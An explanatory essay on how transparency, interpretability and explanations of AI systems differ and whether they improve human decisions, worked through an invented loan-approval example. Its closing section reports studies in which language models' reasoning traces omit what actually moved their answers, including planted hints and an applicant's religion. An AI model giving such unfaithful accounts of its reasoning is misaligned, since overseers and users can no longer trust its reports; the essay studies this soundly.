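# Transparency, interpretability and explanation in AI systems, and whether they change human decisions

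## What happens when a person decides with advice from an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on many decisions by giving an estimate or a recommendation, while a person makes the final choice and is responsible for it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) mentions breast cancer screening and lending among the areas where this already happens. Some of the advice is wrong, and the systems are often too complicated for their users to understand, so there is demand for AI that is transparent, interpretable and explainable. These three goals differ, though people often treat them as the same. In the United States, the law meets part of this demand, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a statement of reasons when they turn down a loan (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being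 to a Percentage’*). Much of this rests on the expectation that people will make better use of a system's advice if they can see why it was given.

### A loan application

A loan officer at a bank is reviewing an application for a £10,000 loan. The applicant earns £30,000 a year, has held the same job for six years, owes little elsewhere and, according to the credit file, missed one card payment last year. The bank's software estimates a 62% chance that the applicant will repay. The bank prefers to lend at 70% or above, so the software recommends refusing the loan, and the officer can accept or reject that recommendation.

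The software contains a *model*, a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case into an output. A computer fitted this rule to the records of thousands of past loans whose outcomes the bank knew. Each fact, such as income or years in the job, is an *input feature*, and the 62% that comes out is the *prediction*. The *advice* is what the officer sees and can act on, here the prediction and the recommendation to refuse. The *decision* is what the officer then does. An explanation usually concerns the prediction, while the bank and the applicant care about the decision. The recommendation to refuse also depends on the 70% threshold, which is the bank's policy and not part of the model, so even a perfect explanation of the 62% would not show whether the threshold is sensible.

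If the screen shows only the number and the recommendation, the officer has *prediction-only advice*. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare advice that includes one with prediction-only advice, rather than with no software.

### What an explanation looks like

Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) lists feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples as the most common kinds of explanation in decision support. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Language models have added written explanations and reasoning traces.

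A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its share in the prediction. Suppose the model's estimate for an average applicant is 75%. Next to the 62%, the officer might see:

- missed payment: −12 points
- income: −9 points
- years in the job: +5 points
- other debts: +3 points

The scores add up to the 13 points that separate this applicant from the average one. One popular way to compute them comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's share is the average difference that their presence makes, taken over all the groups they could join. For the loan, a program starts from the average applicant and swaps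 in this applicant's real values in various combinations. Swapping in the income alone might lower the estimate by 5 points. Swapping it in when the missed payment is already there might lower it by 13, if a low income counts for more in someone with a blemished record. The average of the two is 9, and that is the score for income. (The other two features, in this invented case, make no difference to the sum.)

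*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a general method based on this idea. Another well-known method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on cases close to the one being explained and takes the scores from that formula. The scores usually appear as a heat map on a photograph or scan, and as highlighted words in text.

A *counterfactual* names a change to an application that would have changed the outcome, such as £5,000 more income turning a refusal into an approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for people whom an automated system has turned down. A program finds a counterfactual by keeping the model fixed and searching for the smallest change to the application that produces the desired output, so nobody needs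 to look inside the model. "Smallest" has to be defined, since there is no natural way to weigh a pound of income against a year of employment, and several quite different changes may produce the same output. A counterfactual can also change more than one feature. In an example from *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), a refused applicant would have needed an income of $35,000 instead of $30,000 and a balance of $400 instead of $200.

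The officer might instead see *similar past cases*, such as an earlier applicant who earned £31,000, had been in the job for five years, had missed one payment, and stopped repaying in the second year. A program finds such a case by searching the records used to fit the model for those most similar to the new application. Binns and colleagues tested this and other forms of explanation on members of the public, some of whom were unimpressed. One participant objected that a bad outcome for the earlier person proves little about the later one, because other factors may have contributed.

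A *written explanation* gives reasons in ordinary sentences: "I would refuse. The applicant missed a payment last year, and the income is modest for a loan of this size." A language model generates it piece by piece from the application, the recommendation and a request for reasons. A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer when it is itself the adviser. The trace might start with a calculation that repayments come to about £320 a month on a monthly income of £2,500 before tax, followed by a note of the missed payment, a comparison of the two and then a recommendation. The model generates the trace like any other text, then generates the answer with the trace as part of its input.

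These forms suit different readers. Wachter and colleagues had in mind an applicant who wants to understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time, and the figure of £5,000 is useful for that. The officer has to judge whether 62% is a good estimate for this applicant, and the £5,000 helps very little with that. A score of −12 for a missed payment at least points to an entry that the officer can check.

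### Following and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow it or reject it. When the recommendation is to refuse, the four outcomes look like this:

| | Officer follows the advice and refuses | Officer rejects the advice and approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right:** the applicant would not have repaid | The bank avoids a loss | The bank loses money (*under-reliance*) |
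| **Advice is wrong:** the applicant would have repaid | The applicant goes without a loan and the bank without the interest (*over-reliance*) | The bank makes a good loan |

*Appropriate reliance* is following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

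In real lending, it can be hard to tell which row of the table a case belongs to. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank seldom learns which refusals were mistakes. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing tasks whose answers they already know. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers knew which were which.

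Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option. So if loan officers report in a survey that they trust the software more now that it comes with explanations, their answers don't show whether they follow it in the right cases.

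An officer can make more right decisions than the model alone by rejecting its advice in the right cases. Suppose the advice is right for 80 applications out of 100. An officer who follows all of it makes 80 right decisions and over-relies on the model in the other 20. A second officer who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but also 5 of the right ones, makes 90 right decisions. People hope that explanations will help officers tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

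### The chain of expectations

The hope is that making an AI system's workings visible will help its users understand what it did, see when it is wrong, and so make better decisions. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes the two middle steps, stating that explanations let users understand how a system processes data and aim to make them aware of bias and malfunctions.

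An explanation can help the loan officer as intended. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. The officer sees that the attribution assigns 12 points to the missed payment, finds this odd for someone with such a steady record, calls the card company, learns of the mix-up and approves the loan. But whether each of these steps happens in practice is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

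Giving people access to a system's inner workings does not guarantee that anyone understands it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, a type of model made of many simple connected units, to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student. Even this small model contained 941 adjustable numbers. If a university published all of them, a student would be no closer to knowing why their predicted grade was low. An explanation can also be clear to the officer but misdescribe the model, leaving the officer with a false understanding of how the system works.

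People who understand a system do not necessarily spot its errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine they were applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions by an algorithm. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Three other groups saw which features counted in the decision and how much, and one of these also saw the exact rule. When asked afterwards which feature mattered, 67% of the first group answered correctly, and the other groups did better by 16 to 18 percentage points. But the other groups were less likely to challenge a refusal in which the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. In the first group 51% challenged it, and the share was 11 to 20 percentage points lower in the others. Belton and colleagues suggest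 that people who see the algorithm's logic may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether that logic makes sense.

The participants were not loan officers, and every group saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how having an explanation compares with having none. Understanding also has more than one part, and two of the three better-informed groups did worse than the first group on a question about the algorithm's role in the process. Still, knowledge of what drove the decisions went up while detection of bad logic went down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such knowledge helps people detect bad logic.

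People cannot detect some errors in an AI system's advice when they make a decision. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If the applicant loses their job a month after signing, the officer could not have foreseen it from any explanation of how the model reached its estimate.

Decisions can also improve without this chain, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and follow the advice more often, whatever its quality. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. In the example of the 100 applications,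 if an explanation makes the officer 5 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, the officer will on average follow 4 more of the 80 right recommendations and 1 more of the 20 wrong ones. That is a net gain of 3 right decisions, even though the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were wrong more often than right, the same change would make decisions worse on average.

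The step from seeing an error to deciding better looks like the most reliable one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an exploratory study in which over-reliance averaged 0% among participants whose explanations made the AI's mistakes most obvious. This suggests that people seldom agree with an AI when they know it is wrong, though a larger sample might give a figure above 0%. The loan example makes this step look easier than it often is, because with only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. A doctor who sees that a suggested diagnosis is mistaken still has to find the correct one. And a loan officer who is sure that the software is wrong may still refuse the applicant if an override needs a manager's signature and a bad loan would count against the officer but a lost customer would not.

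## How do transparency, interpretability and explanation differ?

A bank could make its lending software more transparent by publishing the model, make it more interpretable by replacing the model with one simple enough to work through by hand, or explain its recommendations by showing reasons next to each one. But people use all three words for all three measures, and researchers are hardly more consistent. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that no broadly agreed definitions exist. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 common terms, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", that researchers often swap for one another without defining them. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, papers with "explainability" in their titles are sometimes about interpretability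 and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

Recent work has not settled what "interpretable" means. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) lists several current meanings of "interpretable model", including a model that a person can take in all at once and one whose components a person can adjust one at a time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined.

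### The main definitions

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) both objected that computer scientists were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) drew on philosophy and psychology to describe how people explain things to each other. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that designers should build models that need no separate explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about 400 publications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made an official attempt to define these terms in *AI RMF 1.0*, its guidance on managing AI risks.

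| | Transparency | Interpretability | Explanation or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding the mechanism by which the model works | Several ideas under one name, including both transparency and post hoc explanation | *Post hoc*: useful information drawn from a finished model, often without showing how it works |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No definition | The ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human | No formal definition yet |
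| Miller | No definition | How well an observer can understand the cause of a decision; the same as explainability | An answer to a why-question, and one way to reach that understanding |
| Rudin | Understanding how all the variables in a model relate to each other jointly | A limit on the model's form that makes it useful to someone or true to what is known of the subject | In common use, a second model that imitates most of what a black box does |
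| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A model that people can understand by itself | A passive property: how far the model makes sense to an observer | An active one: the details or reasons a model gives a certain audience to make its functioning clear |
| NIST | How much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people dealing with it ("what happened") | The meaning of the output, given the system's purpose ("why") | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation ("how") |

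The biggest disagreement is over transparency. For NIST, a system is transparent if people can get information about it. For Lipton and for Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it is transparent if people can understand the model. (NIST does add that meaningful transparency has to suit the role and knowledge of the person who gets the information.)

Lipton splits transparency into three levels. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. For example, one branch of a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about a case) might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that fitted the model to the data. For some simple models, mathematicians can prove that this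 procedure always reaches the same solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks.

A credit score that adds up points for five facts has high simulatability and decomposability. With 5,000 facts, nobody could work through the whole calculation, although each entry might still make sense. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a huge linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Individual weights can also mislead, because a linear model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

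*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adopts Lipton's scheme but changes the meaning of algorithmic transparency. It uses the term to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the finished model rather than of how it was fitted. NIST has also changed its own usage. Its 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risk ties transparency to whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision.

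NIST's split between "how" and "why" also differs from the usage of many computer scientists, who would call an understanding of the mechanism interpretability. Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues, in *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, draw nearly the same distinctions as NIST but make each concept depend on the one before it. Explaining an algorithm requires information about it, and interpreting it also requires knowing the context and how the variables are related in reality. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which fitted the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor could follow the model's arithmetic perfectly without knowing about the treatment. In the terms of Tomova and colleagues, the model would be explainable to that doctor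 but not interpretable.

Lawyers use "transparency" more widely still. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) compares how computer scientists use the term with how it is used in the 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act. Researchers who work on explainable AI tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and as an end in itself. In the proposal, it is a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable, and it covers instructions for users, technical documentation, logs of the system's operation and notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI. Mittelstadt similarly uses "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system, and "interpretability" for how the model works.

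### Definitions that keep the goals apart

Anyone who wants to know which of these measures changes decisions needs definitions under which each goal can succeed or fail without the others. The following do that:

- *Transparency* is the availability of information about an AI system (its data, design, testing, use and workings) to someone who has a reason to want it.
- *Interpretability* is how far a person can understand how the model itself turns inputs into outputs.
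- An *explanation* is an account, given to a particular person, of why the system produced an output or behaves as it does.
- *Explainability* is the capacity of a system to be given such explanations, whether or not anyone can understand its workings directly.

The definition of transparency follows NIST and legal usage. If transparency meant that people understand the model, we would need another word for what a company withholds when it keeps a simple formula secret. The definition specifies who receives the information because a regulator may receive information that an applicant does not.

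Interpretability in this sense covers most of what Lipton calls transparency. The words "the model itself" rule out Miller's equation of interpretability with explainability. If understanding from any source counted, attaching a good summary of a model's reasons would make the model more interpretable, however complex it was. The definition also leaves out the knowledge of the world that Tomova and colleagues require. The doctor in the pneumonia example badly needs that knowledge, but more study of the model would not supply it, because it is about patients and hospitals.

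Sokol and Flach also distinguish functional from structural understanding, using the example of a light switch. Someone who knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb has a functional understanding of it. Knowing that the switch closes an electrical circuit is structural understanding, which also applies to other circuits. A loan officer understands the software functionally if she has noticed over the years that it marks people down for missed payments. Interpretability requires at least some structural understanding.

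Explanation is the hardest of the three to define, and philosophers have worked on it for much longer than computer scientists. Some philosophers, such as Robert Nozick, treat it as a relation between facts that holds whether or not anyone knows about it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that this view is of almost no use for automated decisions. They give the example of someone asking why a car is red. Possible answers are that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that somebody painted it red, and that red is the owner's favourite colour. All of these may be true, but a physics teacher and a car dealer would not accept the same one. In their view, a reason explains something only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. A bank that tells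 a refused applicant only that the algorithm rejected them has given a reason, but has not explained the refusal.

Miller adds that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The loan officer may wonder why the software recommended refusal rather than approval, or why it recommended refusing this applicant but approving another with the same income. These questions need different answers, and a list of scores that compares the applicant with the average applicant may answer neither.

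All this supports a definition of explanation that includes the person who receives it. But Besold and Uckelman's conditions work better as standards for a good explanation than as part of the definition. If an account had to be roughly true to count as an explanation, it would make no sense to ask whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Rudin prefers to restrict the word, and suggests calling imitations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends". That would prevent some confusion, but the wider usage is probably too common to undo.

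Miller, following earlier work, describes a *justification* as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Saying that the stop was lawful and safe justifies it without explaining how the system got from the camera input to braking.

### Understanding that is built in or added later

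Designers can build a model simple enough for people to follow, or someone can use a separate method to explain the model's output afterward, which is called a *post hoc* explanation. Rudin wants designers to build simple models for high-stakes decisions. They might limit the model to a handful of inputs, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. They might also constrain it to follow a known pattern, for instance that the estimated risk never falls as the number of missed payments rises. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation matches what the model computes. With a post hoc explanation, the model and the explanation can each be wrong.

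Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models predict less well. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did.

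Both examples rely on structured data with meaningful entries, such as ages and inspection records. For images, Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define, but she expects that designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Gyevnar and colleagues hold the more common view that readable models are usually somewhat less accurate. Lipton sees an advantage in post hoc methods because they leave the model's performance unchanged. He also points out that people explain their own decisions in a similar way, giving reasons that may come from a different process than the decisions did.

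So the dispute depends a good deal on the type of data. A bank with a table of incomes and payment records has little excuse for not trying a short rule first. If the bank wants software to read applicants' letters and bank statements, there is probably no short rule it could use instead.

Post hoc methods can be useful even for a readable type of model. Sokol and Flach describe decision trees that are too large for most people to follow. A program can search such a tree for a similar case with a different prediction and show the user only that case.

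### Four cases that separate the goals

The numbers inside a model, known as its weights, can be public without anyone understanding them. The network that Wachter and colleagues trained is a small example, with 941 weights. Anyone can download large language models that contain billions. This makes the models more transparent, but no one can read from the weights why a model gives a particular answer. Mittelstadt counts such models as black boxes, even though their contents are known, because they are too complex to comprehend. Transparency also covers which data the developer used and how it tested the model, which the weights do not show.

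**A short scoring rule that the owner keeps secret.** The bank's software could be a five-line points card that neither the officers nor the applicants may see. The rule would be interpretable, because anyone who saw it would understand it within a minute, but it would not be transparent. Banks have a reason to keep such a rule secret, since applicants can game a rule they know. Lipton mentions people who ask for higher credit limits without spending more, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. Software companies have a reason too, because, as Rudin notes, it is hard to charge for each prediction if the customer could make it with three rules.

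Rudin uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated to understand and for models that are proprietary. The two look the same to the officer but need different remedies. Disclosing how the model works would immediately solve the problem with the points card, but it would not help with a neural network.

Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. Researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its explanations could sound right and still misdescribe what the first model was doing. They did not make the first model itself any easier to understand.

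A system can be transparent and interpretable without giving the people it affects an explanation. The bank, for example, could publish its points card on its website but send refused applicants a letter that says only "declined". Some applicants could work out the reason from the card, but many could not. Gyevnar and colleagues make this point about linear models, which a reasonably skilled user can follow but whose weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

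*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the first expert systems, which drew conclusions from written rules, explained a conclusion by displaying the rules that had led to it. Users could read those rules, but the display left out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them. Čyras and colleagues therefore doubt that a modern system counts as explainable just because it works with readable symbols.

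### Why it matters who is asking

A developer who has spent a year on the bank's model may understand it well, while the officer who uses it every day does not. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, therefore think that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable. They distinguish six roles, and a loan application involves all of them:

- The *creators* own or build the software. They want to improve it, and need both information about its workings and explanations of its outputs.
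- The *operators* are the staff who enter the application and see the result.
- The *executors* make the decision. They may be senior employees who set the bank's rules, or the officer, if the officer is free to reject the advice. Explanations matter to them more than transparency does.
- The *decision-subject* is the applicant, who may want to contest the refusal or get a better score next time. The lender may not want to help with that, for fear of gaming.
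- The *data-subjects* are earlier borrowers whose records went into the model. They never see an output, so only transparency can do anything for them.
- The *examiners* are regulators or an ombudsman.

Background knowledge affects how people understand the same information. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical training wrongly assumed that the question at the top of a decision tree diagram was the most important one. The time people have to understand an explanation also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions at a patient's bedside, where an explanation has to make sense quickly, with scientific work, where the reader may have hours or days.

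Several definitions include this dependence on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition starts with the words "Given an audience", and Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge the relevance of an interpretation relative to its human audience. Some models are too complicated for anyone to understand, whatever their training, so interpretability isn't a matter of taste. For other models, a developer's claim that the model is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

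### Is the difference only a matter of words?

A sceptic could say that this whole debate is about labels. Sokol and Flach found circular definitions, such as one that calls something explainable when we can interpret it. They also complain that some researchers merely label the data, the model and the prediction with different words. Swapping NIST's definitions of explainability and interpretability would not change how any AI system works.

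Transparency, interpretability and explanation are different goals because a researcher would have to test for each in a different way, though the sceptic is right that the choice of labels is arbitrary. To test transparency, an auditor can list what a particular person ought to be able to find out, such as the source of the data or the results of past tests, and check whether that person can get it. The system passes if they can, even if nobody understands the information.

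Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest tests of interpretability that can be adapted to the loan officer. In *forward simulation*, the officer would see the model and a new application and try to work out the model's prediction. In *counterfactual simulation*, the officer would also see the prediction and say what change to the application would produce a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these tests to work for post hoc explanations too, so interpreting a result requires knowing whether participants saw the model or only an account of it. Those who saw only an account may understand it without understanding the model. Someone who has seen enough cases to guess well can also get a good score from functional understanding alone.

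An explanation succeeds if the person who asked can answer their own question afterwards. Sokol and Flach propose checking this by questioning people, as a teacher tests pupils. A refused applicant might be asked what counted against them and what they could do about it.

A bank could achieve transparency, interpretability or explanation without achieving the other two. It could publish a huge neural network and give no reasons for its outputs, keep a five-line points card secret and give no reasons, or give clear reasons for the outputs of a secret neural network. The goals do support each other in practice, since an officer cannot work through a formula that the bank withholds.

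Passing a forward simulation test also doesn't guarantee that someone can judge the model's advice well. The test measures how accurately people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right, so an officer who reproduces all of the model's mistakes gets full marks.

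## Does an explanation show what the model did?

An explanation can show a loan officer how a model behaves only if it describes the model correctly. Researchers call such an explanation *faithful*. By a common definition, an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*).

Whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did is separate from whether people can understand it. A list of a neural network's weights, for example, is faithful but impossible to follow. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and gives a missed payment and a modest income as its reasons. The loan officer can easily understand this explanation, but it is unfaithful if the applicant's postcode was what tipped the model towards refusal.

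An explanation can also convince people without being faithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that participants judged 66% of an AI's answers correct when they read an argument for each answer, against 57% when they saw the answer alone. Only half of the answers were correct, and a different model had written the arguments.

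### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Feature attributions look more objective than written reasons, because a program calculates them from the model's own outputs. In the loan example, the average applicant served as the *baseline*, the set of values that features take when they count as absent. For exact Shapley values, the program swaps in the applicant's real values in every possible order, and a feature's score is the average of the moves it causes in the output. As a formula, the score of feature *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of other features, of

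|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The part with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features. With two features there are four combinations, but with twenty there are more than a million, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

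### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose there are two lending models. Model A outputs 1 only if the applicant has both a high income and a long credit history. Model B adds 0.5 for each. The baseline is an applicant with neither.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High income only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Long history only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For an applicant who has both, adding income first leaves model A's output at 0, and adding the credit history then raises it to 1. If the history goes in first, adding income raises the output to 1 instead. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. In model B, each feature adds 0.5 in either order. The officer therefore sees the same explanation from both models, 0.5 for income and 0.5 for credit history.

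The next applicant has a high income and a short history. Model A outputs 0 and model B outputs 0.5, so a bank that lends at 0.5 or above would refuse this person if it used model A and approve them if it used model B. An officer who remembers that income was "worth" 0.5 will predict model B's output correctly but get model A's wrong.

The scores correctly divide the model's output for one applicant between two features, averaged over the orders in which the features are considered. But most readers will take the scores as a guide to how the model uses income in general. For model A that reading is wrong, and the officer would see nothing on the screen to indicate this.

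A score for the *pair* would distinguish the models. For model A, income and history would each get 0 and the pair would get 1, while for model B they would each get 0.5 and the pair would get 0. In a blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg about a general version of this idea. Scores for combinations of features reproduce a model exactly if they go up to the largest combination the model uses. But twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, too many for anyone to read. Simple scores for a complex network average over a vast number of combinations, and on this account those combinations can't be reduced to anything meaningful.

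The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with a high income and a short history, the applicant with both features gets 0 for income from either model, because their income matches the baseline's. Their history scores 1 in model A and 0.5 in model B. An officer who doesn't know the baseline can't tell what the scores compare the applicant with.

### When methods disagree

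Shapley values are one of several reasonable ways to assign credit to features. Another is to remove each of the applicant's features in turn and record how far the output falls. For model A this gives 1 and 1, because removing either feature returns the output to its baseline value. A third method is to add each feature to the baseline by itself and record how far the output rises, which gives 0 and 0 for model A. The three methods therefore give each feature half, all or none of the credit for the same prediction. For model B all three methods give 0.5 and 0.5, because its features do not interact.

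In real models, features interact a great deal. According to von Luxburg's talk, popular methods such as SHAP and LIME give very different explanations of the same prediction, and a single method's scores can change a lot when developers slightly change how they train the model. Von Luxburg concluded that a bank can use this variation to avoid telling refused applicants the real reason, which it may want to do if it fears they will game the model. It can choose from many methods and settings to find an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides what matters. A legal right to an explanation would not prevent this. The loan officer and the bank's developers presumably want to know what the model does, so they are in a better position, but they still have to choose a method.

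### Testing explanations against the model

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. Researchers instead test explanations by changing the model or its input and looking at what happens.

An early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested heat maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. Some methods' maps did, but those from two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These maps looked like good explanations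 because they still outlined the objects in the picture.

This is a minimum standard, because a heat map can change with the weights and still be wrong about them. Newer methods do not always meet it. *Compared to What?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues in which several techniques for studying the inside of a network gave plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

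Karvonen and colleagues use a more demanding test, which is whether an explanation predicts what the model does when the input changes. In one of their cases, the language model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and got the range of a random number wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake, and when the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made it in only 1 of 30 attempts. They do not treat the written explanations from such investigations as true in themselves, because many are compelling but probably wrong in part. Only the measured outcomes count. (Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI agent to predict these outcomes.)

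The same test reveals the problem with models A and B. The officer's software could shorten the applicant's credit history, run the model again and show the result. That result would be 0 for one model and 0.5 for the other.

### Do reasoning traces mention what moved the answer?

A reasoning trace can also fail to show what the model did, even though the model writes it before the answer and uses it as input. The model may use information that it never writes down, or write steps that make no difference to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires each step to matter to the conclusion. If a trace contains the step "the applicant missed a payment" and the model still recommends refusal when someone changes this to "the applicant has never missed a payment", the step fails that requirement.

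The most common test is to plant a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought that answer was correct, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young assumed that the hint had influenced it, and a separate language model judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged that influence.

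The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key but only 35.5% for those that appealed to the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young also used a second procedure, which accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. Under this procedure, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a trace can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer. A user who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who reads the trace, since a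 rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers.

Models' explanations can omit ordinary facts about an applicant that influenced the decision, as well as artificial, planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. They compared the decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if the application said they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either line of reasoning would have looked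 sensible to a loan officer who saw it alone.

Such omissions were far from universal. In 83% of the cases where the method did not flag a factor for a particular model, the reason was that the model had openly cited it.

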